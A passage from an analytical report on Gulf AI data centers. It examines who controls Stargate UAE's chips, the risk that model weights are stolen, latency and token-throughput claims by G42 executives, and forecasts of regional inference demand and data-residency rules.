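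The need for others' consent limits G42, the host of Stargate UAE, much more than it limits OpenAI, the tenant. G42 probably owns the chips, but OpenAI and Oracle operate the site, so G42 couldn't easily start a training run of its own. The Emirati government could seize the buildings, but it would then risk losing access to American chips and would still need people and software able to train a frontier model. OpenAI could decide to train there itself, and the published export rules for the UAE don't distinguish training from inference.

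A lab has less freedom to reassign chips when a cloud company serves its models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that developers may not control the chips their cloud partners use, and so may be unable to move them to research. Microsoft's chips in the UAE, for example, give customers access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably only Microsoft could reassign those chips.

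The network is harder to judge from outside because OpenAI has not published its design for the Abu Dhabi site. Inference needs fast links within each group of chips that holds a copy of the model, while pretraining needs them across the whole site. If the operators install only the links inference needs, they will have to add switches and cables before a large pretraining run, which could take the site out of service for a while.

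Idle capacity depends on how many people use the site. If inference kept the chips busy 70 percent of the time, the unused capacity would average about 76,000 H100e. Pretraining can't make good use of chips whose availability varies with customer demand, but reinforcement learning can, because a chip can generate attempts at night and return to serving users in the morning. The site could therefore contribute to training without any formal change of use.

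None of these three conditions protects the weights, because a thief doesn't need the tenant's consent, a training network or idle chips. The 2-trillion-weight model from the earlier example would fit on one large storage drive, and copying it over a 10-gigabit connection would take 27 minutes. Anyone who had the weights could run or modify the model with far less computing power than it took to train.

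Operators can make theft harder by encrypting stored weights and limiting how fast data leaves the building. At 100 megabits a second, the same copy would take almost two days, which gives security staff more time to notice. A site that serves many users needs a faster connection, but operators can set separate limits for the servers that hold the weights. Insiders and physical access are still harder to guard against than at home, because the host country controls the building.

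Hosting also gives a government influence, even if it steals nothing. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect computing power to be one of the most important sources of influence over AI, and think countries with a lot of it on their soil will be much better off. How much influence a host has depends on how easily the tenant could leave. OpenAI could replace the first 200 MW fairly quickly, because it would be a small part of the company's total compute. A full gigawatt would be harder, particularly while chips are scarce.

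## How much inference demand the Gulf could serve

Customers in the Gulf could probably use about a fifth of the AI capacity likely to be running there at the end of 2030, and at most about two-thirds. The rest would have to serve users abroad or train models. Exports will depend mostly on price and on how scarce chips are elsewhere, because location helps less than G42 and the UAE government suggest. They present inference as a natural export because so many people live nearby.

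### The claim about half the world

Talal Al Kaissi, chief executive of G42 Cloud (World Economic Forum, *Talal Al Kaissi*), made the most specific case for exports at a conference on 13 November 2025 (TRENDS Research & Advisory, *TRENDS’ 2nd Annual AI Dialogue to Discuss Tech Diplomacy*, 2025). He said that a gigawatt would produce "quadrillions of tokens per day" and that the UAE could export them up to 3,200 km with a delay below 60 milliseconds, which would put half the world's population within reach (quoted in Dayanand, *The next global crisis?*, Gulf News).

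The population figure predates his speech. The US Department of Commerce wrote "nearly half" when the two presidents unveiled the campus, and Al Otaiba repeated "roughly half" in May 2026. That October, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, spoke of about four billion people. EconoTimes noted that no method had been published for that number.

About 2.4 billion people, or 30 percent of the world, live within just under 3,300 km of Abu Dhabi, according to a rough count by country. That area includes Pakistan, most of India, the Middle East and the Horn of Africa, but not Bangladesh, Indonesia, nearly all of China or most of Europe. An estimate of half of humanity is too high, because the smallest circle that holds that many people has a radius of about 3,300 km and is centered on Myanmar, between India and China.

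Many of them can't use the service yet. Al Kaissi said in the same speech that 3.9 billion people worldwide lack the electricity, internet access or digital skills to benefit from AI. If the share is the same inside the circle, about 1.3 billion people there are potential users.

### Measured delays

The 60 ms figure is more realistic. Light takes about 16 ms to travel 3,200 km through optical fiber, or 32 ms for the round trip. Real cables are longer than a straight line, and equipment along the way adds a little more delay.

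The figures below are round-trip delays from the UAE, published by cloud companies for traffic between their own data centers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, published its figures when it opened its UAE region in 2022. Microsoft's figures are medians it measured in June 2025.

| Destination | Round trip | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Riyadh | 19 ms | AWS |
| Mumbai | 23 ms | AWS |
| Amman | 38 ms | AWS |
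| Central India | 45 ms | Microsoft |
| Singapore | 83 ms | Microsoft |
| Southern France | 103 ms | Microsoft |
| Southern UK | 119 ms | Microsoft |
| Israel | 141 ms | Microsoft |
| Northern South Africa | 254 ms | Microsoft |

India and the Gulf's neighbors are comfortably within 60 ms, but being inside the circle doesn't guarantee a fast connection. Israel is only about 2,000 km away, yet its delay is over 60 ms, probably because the traffic goes through Europe. Microsoft's delay from Israel to southern France is 41 ms, and adding the 103 ms from there to the UAE gives almost exactly the measured delay between Israel and the UAE.

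Xiao claimed a longer reach in December 2026. According to Al Bayan, he estimated that Emirati data centers could reach Singapore in under 50 ms, more than half of Europe in under 60 ms and almost half of Africa in under 100 ms. Singapore is about 5,900 km from Abu Dhabi, so a round trip through ordinary fiber takes at least 59 ms. His figures therefore make sense only as one-way delays, but users wait for the full round trip. Halving Microsoft's round-trip times gives about 42 ms to Singapore and 50 to 60 ms to much of western Europe, close to his estimates.

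### When delay matters

People usually leave only about 200 ms between speakers in a conversation. *InferenceX Articles* (2026), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, identifies real-time assistants and voice as the work where low delay matters most. OpenAI's GPT-Live, for example, can listen and speak at the same time, so users notice any lag immediately.

On Microsoft's network, a round trip from central India takes 45 ms to the UAE and about 240 ms to the eastern United States. That difference could determine whether a conversation with a voice assistant feels natural. A robot that gets instructions from a remote model five times a second has 200 ms for each decision, so it could use a server in the UAE but not one in Virginia.

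Delay matters less for text. At 130 tokens a second, a 1,000-token answer takes almost 8 seconds to write, so another 200 ms adds less than 3 percent.

Network delay matters even less for agents. If an agent works for ten minutes and calls a model 50 times, sending every call from India to Virginia instead of the UAE would add 10 seconds, or under 2 percent. If the agent's tools run in the same building as the model, only the original request and the finished work have to travel that distance.

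This kind of work is now the larger market. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long agent sessions have grown rapidly since November 2025 and dominate production inference traffic. The UAE can sell such work to customers far beyond 3,200 km, but distant data centers can also sell it to customers in the Gulf. Amazon's cloud can already send requests for Anthropic's Claude models from its UAE and Bahrain regions to its regions elsewhere, according to HKU SPACE AI Hub. China is another competitor. *Tokens are China's next goldmine* (People's Daily Online, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, describes servers in China generating tokens for users abroad.

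Where delay does matter, the UAE often has rivals closer to the users. Microsoft and Amazon both have data centers in India. In *African Last-Mile Latency*, Ajao measured the shortest paths to African users from two sites of the hosting company AFRICLOUD. Lisbon reached North and West Africa in 11 to 70 ms, and Johannesburg reached southern and East Africa in 4 to 62 ms. The company was advertising its own locations, but Microsoft's figure of 254 ms between the UAE and South Africa supports the same conclusion. For voice and robots, the UAE's natural market is probably the Gulf and its near neighbors, including Pakistan and perhaps the Horn of Africa.

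### Whether cheap power gives the Gulf a price advantage

Customers will compare prices for work that can run anywhere. Xiao expects the cost of intelligence to eventually equal the cost of energy, which would favor the Gulf, but energy is currently a small part of the cost of intelligence.

SemiAnalysis tested Nvidia's GB300 on recorded coding-agent sessions, running the Chinese model GLM 5.3. Each chip processed 17,187 tokens a second, at a cost of $0.04 per million tokens. A chip needs 2.2 kW of IT power, or about 3.1 kW with cooling and other overhead, so a million tokens take 0.05 kWh. That electricity costs $0.0024 at the Saudi cloud tariff and $0.0045 at the American industrial average, a saving of about 5 percent of the total cost.

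Marks cites a much larger estimate from KAPSARC, which found that cheap electricity cuts the lifetime cost of a Saudi data center by 30 percent. If that estimate uses the same low data center cost as KAPSARC's work on tariffs, it overstates the importance of electricity. A 5 percent saving still matters in a price-sensitive market, but higher borrowing or insurance costs could easily cancel it.

### Whether a gigawatt can produce quadrillions of tokens

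A gigawatt supports about 500,000 GB300s at the Middle East Institute's estimate of 2 kW per chip. To produce one quadrillion (10¹⁵) tokens a day, each chip would need to process:

10¹⁵ ÷ (86,400 seconds × 500,000 chips) ≈ 23,000 tokens per second

"Quadrillions" implies at least two quadrillion tokens a day, or 46,000 tokens per second per chip. The table compares these rates with published results and shows how many tokens 500,000 chips would produce in a day at full speed.

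| Chip and workload | Tokens per second per chip | Quadrillions per day |
|---|---|---|
| GB300, DeepSeek with very long inputs | 226 | 0.01 |
| GB300, DeepSeek-R1, live requests | 8,064 | 0.35 |
| GB300, DeepSeek-R1, no time limit | 9,821 | 0.42 |
| GB200, Kimi K2.5 | 12,587 | 0.54 |
| GB300, GLM 5.3, coding agents | 17,187 | 0.74 |
| Blackwell, gpt-oss-120b | 30,000 | 1.3 |

Only the last result, from Tech Edition (2025), passes one quadrillion. It is for gpt-oss-120b, a small OpenAI model that needs far less computation per token than a frontier model.

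*NVIDIA Sets New MLPerf Inference Records* gives the two DeepSeek-R1 results, which are from the industry benchmark MLPerf. StorageReview reports that Nvidia's largest test used 288 GB300s and reached millions of tokens a second, which fits these rates. The lowest figure, reported by Wccftech, shows how much long inputs can slow a chip.

MLPerf counts only the tokens a model generates, but the coding-agent figure must include input tokens too. Otherwise, a chip generating 130 tokens a second for each user would be serving 132 users at once, each with a very long input. The median input in this benchmark is 140,000 tokens, according to SemiAnalysis. Most of it repeats earlier steps, so the system can read it from a cache with little computation. A gigawatt of capacity could therefore process far more tokens than it generates.

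The two halves of Al Kaissi's claim also conflict. Operators get the most tokens from a chip by processing many users' requests together, which makes each user wait longer. In one SemiAnalysis test, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut a chip's total output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200. At the faster setting, a gigawatt would produce less than 0.01 quadrillion tokens a day. The users who benefit most from a nearby data center need this kind of speed.

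Better software and chips could still make the claim true. Software nearly tripled the DeepSeek-R1 rate for live requests on the same type of chip, from 2,907 tokens a second in the previous MLPerf round. Another 2.9-fold improvement would reach the claimed one quadrillion tokens. Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, may be enough. *Inference TCO & Architecture Analysis* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) found that it did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the GB200 on DeepSeek-R1. On a newer DeepSeek model at high speed, Nvidia measured Vera Rubin's output per megawatt at up to 30 times the GB300's.

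The 100,000 chips in Stargate UAE's first 200 MW would generate about 70 trillion tokens a day if they ran constantly at the current MLPerf benchmark rate for live requests. The full gigawatt could generate a quadrillion a day if most of the other 800 MW gets newer chips.

### Forecasts of demand in the Gulf

Strategy&'s *Meeting the compute imperative in the Gulf countries* (2026) forecasts that the region's own needs will reach 400,000 to 500,000 GPUs by 2028, with inference as the largest source of demand. The consultancy estimated how many tokens AI models would process for the Gulf in training, fine-tuning and inference, then converted them into operations per second and finally into chips.

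For inference, the standard conversion is:

chips = tokens per second × 2 × parameters used per token ÷ (chip speed × utilization)

Strategy& did not publish its values for any of these inputs, and the result is sensitive to them. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so a GB300 serving it at the MLPerf rate runs at only about 12 percent of its maximum 8-bit speed. A forecaster who assumed 40 percent, which is typical for training, would estimate less than a third as many chips.

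The power needed also depends on which chip the forecast means. The GPUs would need 0.9 to 1.1 GW of IT power if they are GB300s, but if they are H100s, GB300s could do the same work with 320 to 400 MW. The lower range looks more likely because Strategy& compares its result with the 200,000 GPUs in xAI's Colossus, most of which were H100s or the similar H200s.

Strategy&, part of PwC, sells advice to governments and companies in the region, so it has a commercial reason to forecast high demand. In its article, Strategy& urges Gulf governments to secure more computing power, but it also warns of overcapacity and expects the Gulf to have spare computing power to export.

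G42 has made its own estimate of the UAE's computing needs. Xiao said the company listed job categories and government priorities by sector, then worked out how much computing each sector would need to become more productive. He concluded that the country needed more capacity but didn't give a figure, according to Al Bayan.

The UAE Embassy says the country has the world's highest rate of AI adoption, and the president wants half of federal government operations to run on agentic AI within two years. But the UAE has only about 11 million people, and even heavy government use may need little power.

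If the government ran 100,000 agents around the clock, each sending one 140,000-token request a minute, they would need about 14,000 GB300 chips and 30 MW, since one chip could serve about seven agents at the GLM 5.3 rate. At six requests a minute each, they would need 180 MW, nearly all of Stargate UAE's first phase. Demand in the Gulf therefore depends much more on how many requests agents send than on how many people use chatbots.

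Marks considers regional customers a reliable source of demand for Humain's data centers but doubts they can fill 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6 GW by 2034. If they can't, Humain would have to compete with established data centers in places like Virginia, Dublin and Singapore for foreign customers. Marks thinks there may not be enough Western customers to fill the gap.

The Strategy& forecast supports his doubt, even though the consultancy is more optimistic than he is. Saudi Arabia has about half of the Gulf monarchies' economic output, and half of the forecast demand would be 160 to 550 MW in 2028, well below Humain's targets.

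### Data-residency rules

Data-residency rules, which require companies or governments to keep certain data within a country, give Gulf data centers some customers that cheaper foreign sites can't serve. According to Strategy&, these rules mean that local data centers must meet much of the demand from government, regulated industries and critical infrastructure. This is probably why OpenAI offers to process some Emirati customers' requests inside the UAE.

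The rules may also keep a customer in place for years. Marks says inference is easy to move but also argues that tenants of Gulf data centers will find it hard to leave once their data and customer relationships are there. Both claims can be true, for different kinds of work. A bank that must keep its records in Saudi Arabia has few alternatives, while a software company running coding agents can switch to another country within days.

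Other countries' data rules can limit how much inference the Gulf exports. The Reserve Bank of India, for example, has required payment companies to store their data only in India since 2018. Similar rules elsewhere would keep banks, hospitals and governments from sending their most sensitive work to Abu Dhabi, however short the network delay. To get around this problem, Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would let data centers in the kingdom host foreign data under foreign law. Other governments would still have to accept the arrangement.

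### How much would have to be exported

The table compares the Strategy& forecast with the middle and high cases for Gulf capacity given earlier. The table assumes that regional demand after 2028 grows at the rate Europe 2031 forecasts for the world's AI data centers, a factor of about 1.8 in two years.

| | UAE and Saudi capacity | Gulf demand | Left for exports or training |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2028, middle case | 0.9 GW | 0.3–1.1 GW | 0–0.6 GW |
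| End of 2030, middle case | 3 GW | 0.6–1.9 GW | 1.1–2.4 GW |
| End of 2030, high case | 8 GW | 0.6–1.9 GW | 6.1–7.4 GW |

In 2028, regional inference demand could fill all the capacity open by then, if the GPUs in the forecast are GB300s. By the end of 2030, it would fill 19 to 65 percent of capacity in the middle case, with the lower end more likely. If the companies built all the capacity in the high case, regional demand would fill at most a quarter of it, and the rest would need other work.

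These estimates of the region's share may be too high. The forecast appears to cover all six Gulf monarchies and includes some training. Microsoft and Amazon will meet part of the demand from their own data centers, which the capacity cases leave out, and customers without data residency requirements can use data centers abroad. But agents could spread faster than Strategy& expected in January 2026.

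It is plausible that the Gulf could find enough foreign work. If each agent makes one request a minute, a gigawatt of GB300s could serve about 3.7 million agents, and 2.4 GW could serve nearly 9 million, equal to only 0.6 percent of India's population. Xiao argues that the world would be short of computing power even if all training stopped, and while chips are scarce, customers may take capacity wherever they can find it.

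The UAE is better placed than Saudi Arabia to export inference because OpenAI already has users around the world and can send their requests to Abu Dhabi. Saudi Arabia's Humain has to find more of its customers itself or rely on tenants such as xAI and Together AI to bring them.
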